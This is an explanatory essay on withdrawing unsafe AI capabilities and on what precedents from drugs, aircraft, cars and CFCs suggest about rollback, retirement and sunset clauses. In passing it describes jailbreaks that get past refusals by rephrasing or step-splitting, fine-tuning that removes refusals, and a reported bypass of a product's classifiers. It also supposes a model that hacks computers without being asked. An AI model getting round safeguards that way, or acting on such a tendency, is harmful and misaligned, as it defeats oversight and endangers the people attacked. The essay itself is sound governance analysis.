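# Withdrawing unsafe AI capabilities: sunset clauses, rollback, removal and retirement

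## What can be withdrawn from an AI system

Developers sometimes discover that an AI model is unsafe only after people have started to use it. The developer or a government may then want to withdraw the whole model, one of its functions, or a single ability such as writing malicious software. How much they can withdraw depends on how the model works and on who holds a copy of it. Engineers do not build a model's abilities as separate parts, so there is usually no single part to remove. Most available methods leave the ability in the model and block access to it.

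### From training to product

A modern AI model is a *neural network*, made of many simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. A *weight* is the number that records the strength of one connection. In the first stage of training, *pre-training*, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file and the hardware to run it has the model. Developers also save versions of the file during training, called *checkpoints*, and can put an older one back into service.

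A second stage, *post-training*, adjusts the same weights. Developers train the model on sample answers, or reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Much of a model's usual behaviour, including its refusal of certain requests, comes from this stage.

Developers then build a product around the weights. They write instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. They add *safeguard classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block or reroute requests and outputs judged dangerous. They may also connect the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The software that lets the model plan and act through those tools over many steps is called *scaffolding*. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the whole system, including the chat window, filters and web access. People use the system through an app or through an *application programming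 interface* (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, unless the model is *open-weight*, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

### Four layers at which to cut

A model that can write working exploits is a good test case. An *exploit* is code that uses a flaw in a program to give an attacker something useful, such as control of the machine. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described as a general-purpose model that was strikingly good at computer security. On one set of flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview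 produced 181, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* recounts that engineers with no formal security training could set it to work overnight and find a complete exploit in the morning. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that it could turn a newly published flaw into an attack in hours, when this used to take weeks. That gives users less time to install the repair.

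SecureWorld noted that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this. The skill seems to have emerged as the model improved generally, and it probably relies on much of the same underlying ability as finding and fixing flaws, which defenders want to keep.

A developer who wants to stop a model from being used to write exploits can change its weights, its trained behaviour, the filters and instructions around it, or who has access to it. Changing the filters and instructions or restricting access is quickest, but neither removes the model's ability to write exploits.

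The bluntest step is to delete every copy of the model's weights, which removes its ability to write exploits along with everything else it could do. The company would still have the training data and the know-how to build an equivalent, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A narrower step is *unlearning*, which changes the weights to remove chosen knowledge or skills and keep the rest. If it worked perfectly, the model would still write ordinary software, but no prompt would get it to write an exploit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists machine unlearning among the field's unsolved problems. One difficulty is *relearning*, in which the lost skill returns after a little further training.

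Changing the trained behaviour is more common. The developer rewards refusals of exploit requests until the model refuses reliably. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit then no longer gets one, but the knowledge stays in the weights. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers can respond to dangers found after release, notes that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability behind them. It adds that such training may reasonably count as removal to the extent that it actually keeps the ability from users. That condition is hard to meet, because a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can bring the exploit back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, jailbreaking has become harder, but users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing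 a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A user with permission to train the model further may be able to remove the refusals altogether.

Filters sit outside a model's weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public but gave Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. Both run on the same underlying model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Classifiers first check requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the system refuses it or hands it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user so, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic explains on its help pages that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search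 results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

Fable 5 users cannot get the exploit as long as the classifiers work, but the model itself has not changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says that without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking capabilities as Mythos. The classifiers also block some harmless requests by mistake, because Anthropic deliberately keeps them broad.

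Tools are also part of this outer layer. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, with suitable scaffolding, turned flaws into exploits without human help. Disconnecting the tools would stop the model from running and correcting its own attempts, but the model could still write the code. A customer who reaches the model through an API could also connect their own tools.

Closing access changes who may use a system but leaves the system as it is. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits was a primary reason for offering it through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing critical software, instead of releasing it generally. The programme's participants could get exploits from the model, as intended, but the public could not. O'Brien and colleagues also describe finer controls, such as blocking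 named users, admitting only listed ones or capping the number of prompts. Even if a company shuts out every customer, the model's weights still exist, the company's staff may still run the model, and a thief could copy it. In November 2026, Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic was setting up new computing systems to protect its weights from theft.

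Because each safeguard can fail, developers combine several, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth in its Second Key Update. This strategy depends on the developer hosting the model. People who download open weights choose their own filters, can train the refusals away, and cannot be made to give the file back. O'Brien and colleagues therefore leave open-weight models out of their scheme.

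### Telling the measures apart

The usual words for withdrawal overlap, but two questions help to separate them: whether the developer can undo the measure, and whether the capability still exists somewhere afterwards.

| Measure | What the developer does | Can the developer undo it? | Does the exploit-writing ability still exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Keeps the model in service but limits its users, functions, tools or volume of use | Yes, quickly | Yes, in the model and for any user still allowed to use it |
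| Rollback | Replaces the deployed version with an earlier one | Yes, by redeploying the newer version | Yes, in the newer weights; also in service if the earlier version had it |
| Suspension | Switches off access, with the possibility of return | Yes | Yes, in the stored weights |
| Retirement | Ends the service for good, usually after notice | Yes, while it keeps the weights | Yes, until it deletes the weights |
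| Unlearning | Changes the weights so that the model loses the skill | Yes, from an old checkpoint or by retraining | In old copies; in the altered model only if the method failed |
| Deletion | Destroys every copy of the weights it holds | No, short of training a new model | Only in copies or models that others hold |

A *sunset clause* ends a permission on a set date unless someone renews it, so it can cause several of these withdrawals without a new decision.

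A rollback helps only if the earlier version doesn't share the problem. Rolling back from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.6 would remove nearly all of the exploit-writing capability from service, because Opus 4.6 had a success rate close to zero when working on its own. When a developer cannot tell whether the previous model is safe, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing that one as well. Their scheme also extends deletion beyond the weights to the data and other systems associated with the model.

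The "somewhere" in the second question includes systems beyond the developer's own servers. After an outside report described a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5*, many less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and other companies' GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the report's single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the result covers one report about fairly routine work, so it does not show how much of Fable 5's full ability exists elsewhere. It does mean that withdrawing Fable 5 would not have eliminated the particular ability the report demonstrated.

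Skills can also spread by *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A model distilled before a withdrawal keeps the skills it learned, even if the original developer deletes everything.

### Capabilities and tendencies

The discussion so far has been about withdrawing a *capability*, which is something a model can do when competently prompted or adapted, whether or not it normally does it. For example, a model that can design a pathogen has a dangerous capability even if it has refused every such request. A *tendency* is what the model does in ordinary use, such as flattering its users by praising bad plans and agreeing with false claims.

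Flattery and pathogen design need different remedies because they cause harm in different ways. Flattery does harm across many ordinary conversations, so a developer can fix most of the problem by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions or restoring a less flattering version. It hardly matters that a user who asks for flattery can still get it. With pathogen design, one complete answer to one determined person may be enough to cause harm, so the developer learns very little from typical conversations. The developer has to remove the knowledge from the weights or keep the model away from people it cannot vet. It also has to test the model with the most skilled prompting it can arrange, because the model's answers to ordinary requests show only what it tends to do.

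Developers often restrict a capability instead of removing it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers could not exclude the possibility in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. The safeguards were meant to block access to a capability that might still be in the weights.

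A model can have both a dangerous capability and a bad tendency, such as one that can break into computers and sometimes does so without being asked. Retraining might remove the tendency without weakening the capability.

### Two early withdrawals

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its exchanges with people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, many of them through a "repeat after me" function, though Tay also produced offensive replies without it. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online during testing and took it down again. Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent, but the suspension became permanent, and that December the company released a different chatbot, Zo.

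In November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a set of six language models for scientific work with between 125 million and 120 billion parameters (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, *Galactica's dis-assemblage*, 2025). Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and a public demo let anyone ask it for summaries or encyclopedia-style articles. Some of its output was plausible but false, and some was offensive. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president of AI research, later said that Meta did this to keep people from being misled, and that Galactica had only ever been a research project (VentureBeat, *What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023). *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) said an improved version would presumably return, but Meta moved on to its Llama models.

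Meta had removed only the demo. Later that month, anyone could still use the model's code, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. The problem with Galactica was mostly that it tended to state falsehoods confidently, and removing the demo kept casual users from mistaking them for science. Removing the demo would have done little about a dangerous capability, because the code was still available.

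Both decisions were also easy because, as O'Brien and colleagues observe, neither system had been online long enough for much to depend on it. They worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model once many other products rely on it. Two weeks after the Galactica demo closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced confident falsehoods, as OpenAI acknowledged at launch. A year later ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, and shutting it down over the same flaw would have cut them all off.

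## How drugs, aircraft, cars and chemicals have been withdrawn

Other industries have withdrawn products that millions of people already relied on. The withdrawals of a painkiller, an airliner, two kinds of automated car and a family of industrial gases are useful precedents. They show what evidence prompted each withdrawal, who had the power to order it, how much of the product it covered, and what had to happen before the product could return or a replacement could be introduced.

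### Vioxx

The drug company Merck began selling Vioxx, its brand of the painkiller rofecoxib, in 1999. Vioxx was a *COX-2 inhibitor*, a type of drug meant to relieve arthritis pain with less risk of stomach ulcers and bleeding than older painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors had written more than 100 million prescriptions for it by September 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Some regulators give drugs and pesticides approvals that lapse unless renewed, but Vioxx's US approval had no end date, so it would stay on sale until someone decided to withdraw it.

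The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial testing whether three years of Vioxx would keep bowel polyps from coming back. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) describe it in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Researchers at 108 centres randomly assigned 2,586 patients to take either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. Outside committees, who did not know either, checked every suspected heart attack, stroke or other clotting event.

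Forty-six patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had confirmed events of this kind. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, where a patient-year is one patient followed for one year. The relative risk was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11, so the true increase could have been anywhere from modest to threefold. Vioxx caused roughly one extra event for every 140 people who took it for a year. The two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months, after which the rate was higher in the Vioxx group.

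The trial had no formal rule for stopping early, but an external safety board monitoring the results recommended ending it about two months early. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told CNN Money (2004) that the company learned of the recommendation on 23 September 2004. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) explains that the agency had not required the withdrawal and had not yet reviewed the data in as much depth as Merck. PBS (2004) reported that Merck thought it could have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but withdrew it because the data raised questions and patients had alternatives. Merck's market value fell by about $26 billion.

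Merck acted within a week of getting the APPROVe result, and the argument since then has been about the four years before. In November 2000 Merck had published VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients in which those on a high dose of Vioxx had five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. VIGOR had no placebo group, because that would have left people with arthritis in untreated pain. The result could therefore mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck favoured the second explanation. The FDA added the finding to the label in April 2002. It could not dictate the wording and spent over a year negotiating with Merck, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Authority To Require Rx Label Changes Would Be "Helpful," Kweder Says*.

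Two FDA officials gave the Senate opposite accounts of this in November 2004. Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, defended the agency. The FDA had insisted on heart monitoring in Merck's later trials, she said, and APPROVe was the first to find a difference against placebo. A placebo-controlled trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no increase at 14 months. (If the risk appears only after 18 months, as it did in APPROVe, 14 months was too soon to look.)

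David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, called Vioxx a profound regulatory failure. Graham (2004), in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, applied the risks found in the VIGOR and APPROVe trials to American users and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Merck and the FDA disputed the estimate (Pink Sheet, *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events*). Graham also made two criticisms that don't depend on it. He said the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it later, which gave its staff a reason to doubt evidence that it was unsafe. He also said the agency treated a drug as safe until someone could show with 95% certainty that it wasn't.

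Gilmartin testified that Merck's combined trials had shown no difference from placebo before APPROVe. Joseph Ross and colleagues later checked this, as HCPLive reported, by pooling the company's placebo-controlled trials in the order the data came in. By December 2000, patients on Vioxx had about twice the rate of deaths and clotting events, but the confidence interval, 0.93 to 5.81, still included no effect. By June 2001 the estimated increase was 35%, on the edge of statistical significance. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, a review in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, points out that conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials was still missing. These findings are compatible, because by 2001 the evidence justified a strong warning and a trial designed to measure heart risk but did not prove harm.

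The withdrawal removed Vioxx from pharmacies, but people still had pills at home. *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals* cites evidence that patients keep using withdrawn drugs for some time, and says about two million people in the United States were taking Vioxx when it was withdrawn. KFF Health News gives the same figure for the whole world. In February 2005 FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return, but Merck never brought it back. Ten of the 32 advisers had previously worked for the companies concerned, according to a *New York Times* inquiry described in *COX-2 Inhibitors* (2005). Some of the obvious substitutes turned out to carry a similar risk, and celecoxib became the only COX-2 inhibitor left on the US market, according to *A review of the benefits and risks of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*.

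### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both crashes, an automated system called MCAS pushed the nose down because of faulty data from a single sensor, and the crew could not recover, according to the magazine Flying. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to update their flight manuals and let the aircraft keep flying.

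China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the day after the second crash, and Britain and the European Union followed on the 12th. The FAA, which had certified the design and knew the aircraft best, was among the last to act. On the 12th it still said it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on the 13th, a few hours after Canada, and explained that new satellite data and evidence from the crash site had linked the two accidents. The FAA may simply have wanted firmer evidence than the others did, though Graham's complaint about the FDA would apply here too, because the FAA was judging its own earlier approval.

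The grounding took the entire fleet out of service. Airlines had fewer than 400 of these aircraft, each with a registration number and a known operator, and nobody can fly an airliner in secret.

Returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service took 20 months, the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history, according to Levin (2020). The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps. Investigators identified seven safety issues. Boeing submitted new software that used two flight control computers at once, and the FAA tested how it behaved when parts failed, audited how Boeing had written it, and flew the modified aircraft. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe tried out the new pilot training with the FAA. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed every proposed fix, and the FAA addressed all the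 board's recommendations on the aircraft's return before lifting the grounding order.

The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, but its *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) required operators to make corrections to the aircraft, train their pilots and carry out maintenance before resuming flights. The FAA kept responsibility for issuing airworthiness certificates for newly built aircraft and inspected each aircraft in person. Other regulators made their own decisions. The European Union cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

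### Driverless cars and a recall by download

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October, 22 days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service, effective immediately. The DMV can do this whenever it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, and a suspension has no set length, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

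The DMV said it acted because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*. KQED reported that Cruise had not disclosed full details of the collision. Cruise said at the time that it had shared its video promptly, but it admitted in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national road safety regulator. Most of the evidence about a driverless car's behaviour comes from its own cameras and computers, so a regulator that can't trust the company has trouble judging the car.

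The order covered every driverless Cruise car in California but let the company test with a safety driver on board. In the terms used for AI models, it restricted the technology and suspended the service. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that a second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had overlapping authority. The city had earlier asked that commission to set safety requirements before letting robotaxis expand, but robotaxis gained full access to San Francisco in August, two months before the collision. According to Motor Authority, the DMV told Cruise what it had to do to regain its permits. Cruise also stopped its driverless service in the rest of the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

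Tesla's recall of Autopilot was closer to how a software company fixes a product. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay alert. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating it in August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. NHTSA can order a recall when a manufacturer refuses one. Tesla disputed the agency's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall just over two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. It sent the cars new software with more prominent warnings and extra checks on the driver, so owners didn't have to visit a garage.

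Ordinary recalls reach far fewer vehicles, because the owner has to bring the car in. The US Government Accountability Office found that manufacturers had repaired an average of 65% of the passenger vehicles recalled between 2000 and 2008. In the mid-2010s, NHTSA still estimated that about a quarter of recalled vehicles went unrepaired. A download almost eliminates this problem, and Tesla's recall had a very high completion rate. In April 2024, however, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's remedy worked, after identifying 20 crashes in cars that had already received it. The agency also observed that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and that drivers could easily reverse it.

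### CFCs

*Chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would deplete the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. A few countries banned CFCs in most sprays. Governments did not sign an international agreement, the Montreal Protocol, until September 1987, after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol before researchers had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole.

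No single regulator had authority over the world's CFCs, so the Montreal Protocol gave each government a timetable for phasing them out. The first version required industrialised countries to halve their consumption by the end of the century. As the evidence strengthened and substitutes appeared, governments amended it to require a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, with a freeze in 1999, a 50% cut by 2005 and an 85% cut by 2007. Governments could apply for exemptions for essential uses that had no acceptable substitute, and for years the most important of these was asthma inhalers. Richer countries paid into a Multilateral Fund that covered the extra cost of switching in poorer ones. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so that producers could not avoid the limits by moving there.

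The Montreal Protocol ended nearly all reported production of CFCs but did not recall those already in use. Old refrigerators and foam kept leaking them for decades.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the concentration of CFC-11, one of the phased-out gases, was falling more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. A team led by Matthew Rigby then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped back. The violation had gone publicly unnoticed for about six years. Scientists found it only because CFC-11 drifts around the world and they were still measuring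 it long after the phase-out.

### What carries over to AI

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it faster and more completely than Merck could withdraw Vioxx, because users have no copies of the model. But recovering the product accounted for little of the delay in these cases. Merck withdrew Vioxx within a week of learning the results of the APPROVe trial, but nearly four years after it published the VIGOR trial. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years before Tesla sent out its software update. Being able to switch a model off does not shorten the time it takes to decide to do so. The office that approved a product may also be slow to admit a mistake. An AI company that decides whether its own released model is safe has the same conflict of interest, and also has revenue at stake.

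Instant withdrawal also gives users no time to prepare. CFC manufacturers and their customers had years of notice, exemptions where no substitute existed, and, in poorer countries, money to help them switch. A business that runs on a hosted model could lose it in an afternoon. The developer can reduce the damage by arranging a fallback in advance, which will also make it easier to switch off the model when necessary.

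A developer can switch a model back on as easily as it switched it off, so the conditions for return matter even more than they did for the 737 MAX. The FAA's procedure would transfer well in outline: identify what failed, test the repair under conditions that could break it, and have people who did not approve the original check the work. The MAX was grounded for twenty months, which is probably too long for software that its developer replaces several times a year. A government would also need the legal power to impose such conditions on an AI company. The Tesla case is a reason to keep measuring how well a safeguard works after the model returns, because installing it on every copy does not show that it works.

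Harm from AI misuse will often be harder to trace than a plane crash. Vioxx posed a similar problem, because heart attacks are common enough among elderly patients that no single doctor would suspect the drug. Voluntary reports from doctors and patients were little help. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases* found that the World Health Organization's database crossed its warning threshold for Vioxx and heart attacks only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* estimates that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. Computer break-ins are also already common, and victims rarely learn which AI model, if any, helped the attacker.

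A randomised trial established that Vioxx caused harm, but researchers can't randomly assign criminals to use an AI model or go without it. AI developers do have an advantage over drug companies, because they can test directly for a dangerous capability before anyone is hurt. Anthropic, for example, counted the exploits that Mythos Preview produced. Developers may also keep records of what users asked, but outsiders can't normally see them and so depend on the developer for evidence, as the DMV depended on Cruise. A duty to hand over complete evidence after an incident would therefore be worth having.

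Substitutes make withdrawal easier for honest users. Merck cited them as a reason to pull Vioxx, and most people who lost one AI model could move to a competitor's. But substitutes also make withdrawal less effective against attackers. A patient who changes painkillers may lower their own risk, whereas an attacker who moves to another sufficiently capable model is as dangerous to everyone else as before. As a small example, Anthropic found that several other models could reproduce the exploit reported from Fable 5. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by covering all the main producers and penalising trade with countries outside the agreement. It was helped by the fact that a fairly small number of companies made CFCs and some of them expected to profit from the replacements. AI companies would be giving up a capability that their customers want and their rivals might keep.

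The analogy is weakest for copying. Building another 737 MAX requires a factory. Illegal producers of CFC-11 needed chemicals and equipment, and monitoring stations could detect the gas they released. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and running them releases nothing that a distant station could measure. While the developer holds the only copies, it can still do something like a recall. After it publishes the weights, the closest precedent is the CFCs in old refrigerators and foam, which the treaty left in place. That stock shrinks as the gas leaks out, but people can keep copying a downloaded model indefinitely.

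## Permissions that expire: how sunset clauses work

A regulator that wants a product off the market usually has to open a case, gather evidence and defend its decision while sales continue. Under a sunset clause, whoever wants the product to stay has to make the case for renewal before the permission expires. If the US approval for Vioxx had carried such a clause, Merck would eventually have had to show the FDA that the drug was still worth its risks.

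### What an end date changes

Most writing on sunset clauses concerns laws. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) points out that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, since a legislature can extend a temporary law and repeal a permanent one. The default matters because supporters of a permanent law only have to block its repeal, which is much easier than assembling a majority again to extend an expiring one.

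Product approvals work the same way. An agency that is short of staff, worried about a lawsuit or unsure of the evidence tends to do nothing. Doing nothing keeps a product on sale if its approval is permanent, but takes it off the market if the approval expires.

The idea is old. The US Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that it would make Congress reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance each time to warn the public.

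A sunset clause can end a permission or a restriction. A company has to stop selling a drug when its permission lapses, whereas the end of a ban lets people resume what it prohibited. The US ban on certain assault weapons, passed in 1994, had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it run out in 2004. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments put end dates on emergency restrictions so that they would last no longer than necessary, according to Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022). The effect of a sunset clause in an AI law therefore depends on what expires.

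Expiry can also depend on a condition instead of a date. A drug's approval might end if the company misses the deadline for a required study. An AI model's approval might end if tests show that it has crossed a *capability threshold*, a level of measured ability that calls for stronger safeguards. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they leave. Everyone knows a fixed date in advance, but someone has to establish that a condition has occurred, and often only the company has the data. However, a condition can end a permission years before a fixed date would. A drafter can use both, so that the permission still ends on the date if nobody reports that the condition has occurred.

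### The drafter's choices

If a government decided to approve AI models for public use for a limited time, the people writing the law would have to settle at least five things.

**Length of term.** A short term catches problems sooner, but it requires more reviews and makes the permission worth less. Gersen gives the standard formula for the value of a permanent benefit, *v*/(1 − δ), where *v* is its yearly value and each year counts for a fraction δ of the one before. A permission that lasts *n* years with no chance of renewal is worth 1 − δⁿ of that. If δ is 0.9 (an invented figure), a three-year permission is worth only 27% of a permanent one, which could deter a company from developing a drug. AI models lose value faster because newer ones replace them. If δ were 0.3 for a model, a three-year permission would be worth 97% of a permanent one. Short terms should therefore discourage investment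 in AI models much less than in drugs.

The developer is the obvious party to apply for renewal, because it has the evidence and profits if the permission is renewed. Gersen adds that repeated applications give a company a reason to be honest, since officials can punish it at the next renewal for what it hid at the last one. Start-up investors do something similar when they pay out money in stages and keep the option to stop.

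**What evidence renewal requires.** A law that only requires developers to report any serious harm they know of would be easy to satisfy, because AI misuse is hard to trace. A stricter law would require new tests of what the model can do, using the best prompting methods and tools available at renewal, because outsiders may have learned to get more out of the model even if its weights haven't changed since the first approval. The law also has to state what happens if the results are inconclusive. If the permission continues anyway, the burden of proof hasn't shifted to the developer.

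A permission may reach its expiry date before the reviewer has decided whether to renew it. If it lapses, users can lose a safe product because of an agency's backlog, but if it continues automatically, the developer gains from every delay. One compromise is a single short extension with tighter restrictions, available only if the developer did not cause the delay.

When a model's permission expires, a law could let existing customers keep using it for a few months while barring new ones. This suits a model with a modest flaw, but it is a poor idea if the model can help someone build a weapon, because the dangerous user may be an existing customer.

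### How much difference review makes

A simple calculation shows how the length of the term and the quality of the review interact. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a regulator reviews a model every *T* years, and the model becomes unsafe at a random moment between two reviews, perhaps because someone publishes a way to extract a dangerous skill. The next review is on average *T*/2 years away. Suppose also that each review catches the problem with probability *q*. The expected number of reviews that miss it before one succeeds is (1 − *q*)/*q*, and each miss adds another *T* years. The average time for which the public is exposed is therefore

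*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*

With a review every two years and an 80% chance of catching the problem each time, this comes to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 years. If the chance is 20%, it comes to 1 + 8 = 9 years.

| Time between reviews | Exposure if *q* = 0.8 | Exposure if *q* = 0.5 | Exposure if *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 years | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 years | 1.5 years | 3 years | 9 years |
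| 5 years | 3.75 years | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |

If a regulator without a sunset clause needs three years to build a case for withdrawal, reviews every two years do better only if each has a more than even chance of catching the problem. Annual reviews need a chance of about 29%. With a six-year term, even perfect reviews would do no better than having no clause.

More frequent reviews don't help if they become careless. Switching from two-year to one-year reviews lengthens the exposure from 1.5 years to 2 if *q* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Exposure also rises if reviews are late and the permission continues in the meantime. At *q* = 0.8, it goes from 1.5 years to 2.25 if every two-year review comes a year late.

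The formula treats each review as an independent chance to catch a problem, but a test that can't detect a particular skill will miss it every time, and the model will pass indefinitely. The formula also ignores the risk of rejecting safe models. If each review wrongly rejects a safe model 5% of the time, five reviews will remove about 23% of safe models and ten will remove about 40%. Finally, it leaves out the power to act between reviews, which a real regulator would probably keep. A weak review would then do little direct harm, although it would take up staff time and might make the regulator reluctant to act against a product it had just renewed.

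### Makena and the missed condition

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011 through *accelerated approval*, a procedure for drugs that treat serious conditions. The FDA can accept an early sign that such a drug works, provided the company then runs a *confirmatory trial* to show a real benefit to patients.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes two trials of Makena. In the original trial, fewer women on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks of pregnancy, but the researchers had not designed the trial to find out whether the babies were healthier. The confirmatory trial, which was nearly four times as large, found no significant effect on births before 35 weeks or on illness and death among newborns.

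That result came in March 2019. The FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw approval in October 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency granted the request ten months later and held the hearing in October 2022. It withdrew Makena in April 2023, four years after the trial failed, whereas Merck, which did not need anyone's permission, had withdrawn Vioxx within a week.

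Much of the hearing was about why the second trial had failed. Covis Pharma, which by then owned Makena, argued that the trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and so did not overturn the earlier result. The drug centre checked whether race, obstetric history and other differences explained the different results and found no evidence that they did. The FDA's outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit. Thirteen also voted that the evidence as a whole did not show that Makena worked, while one voted that it did and one abstained.

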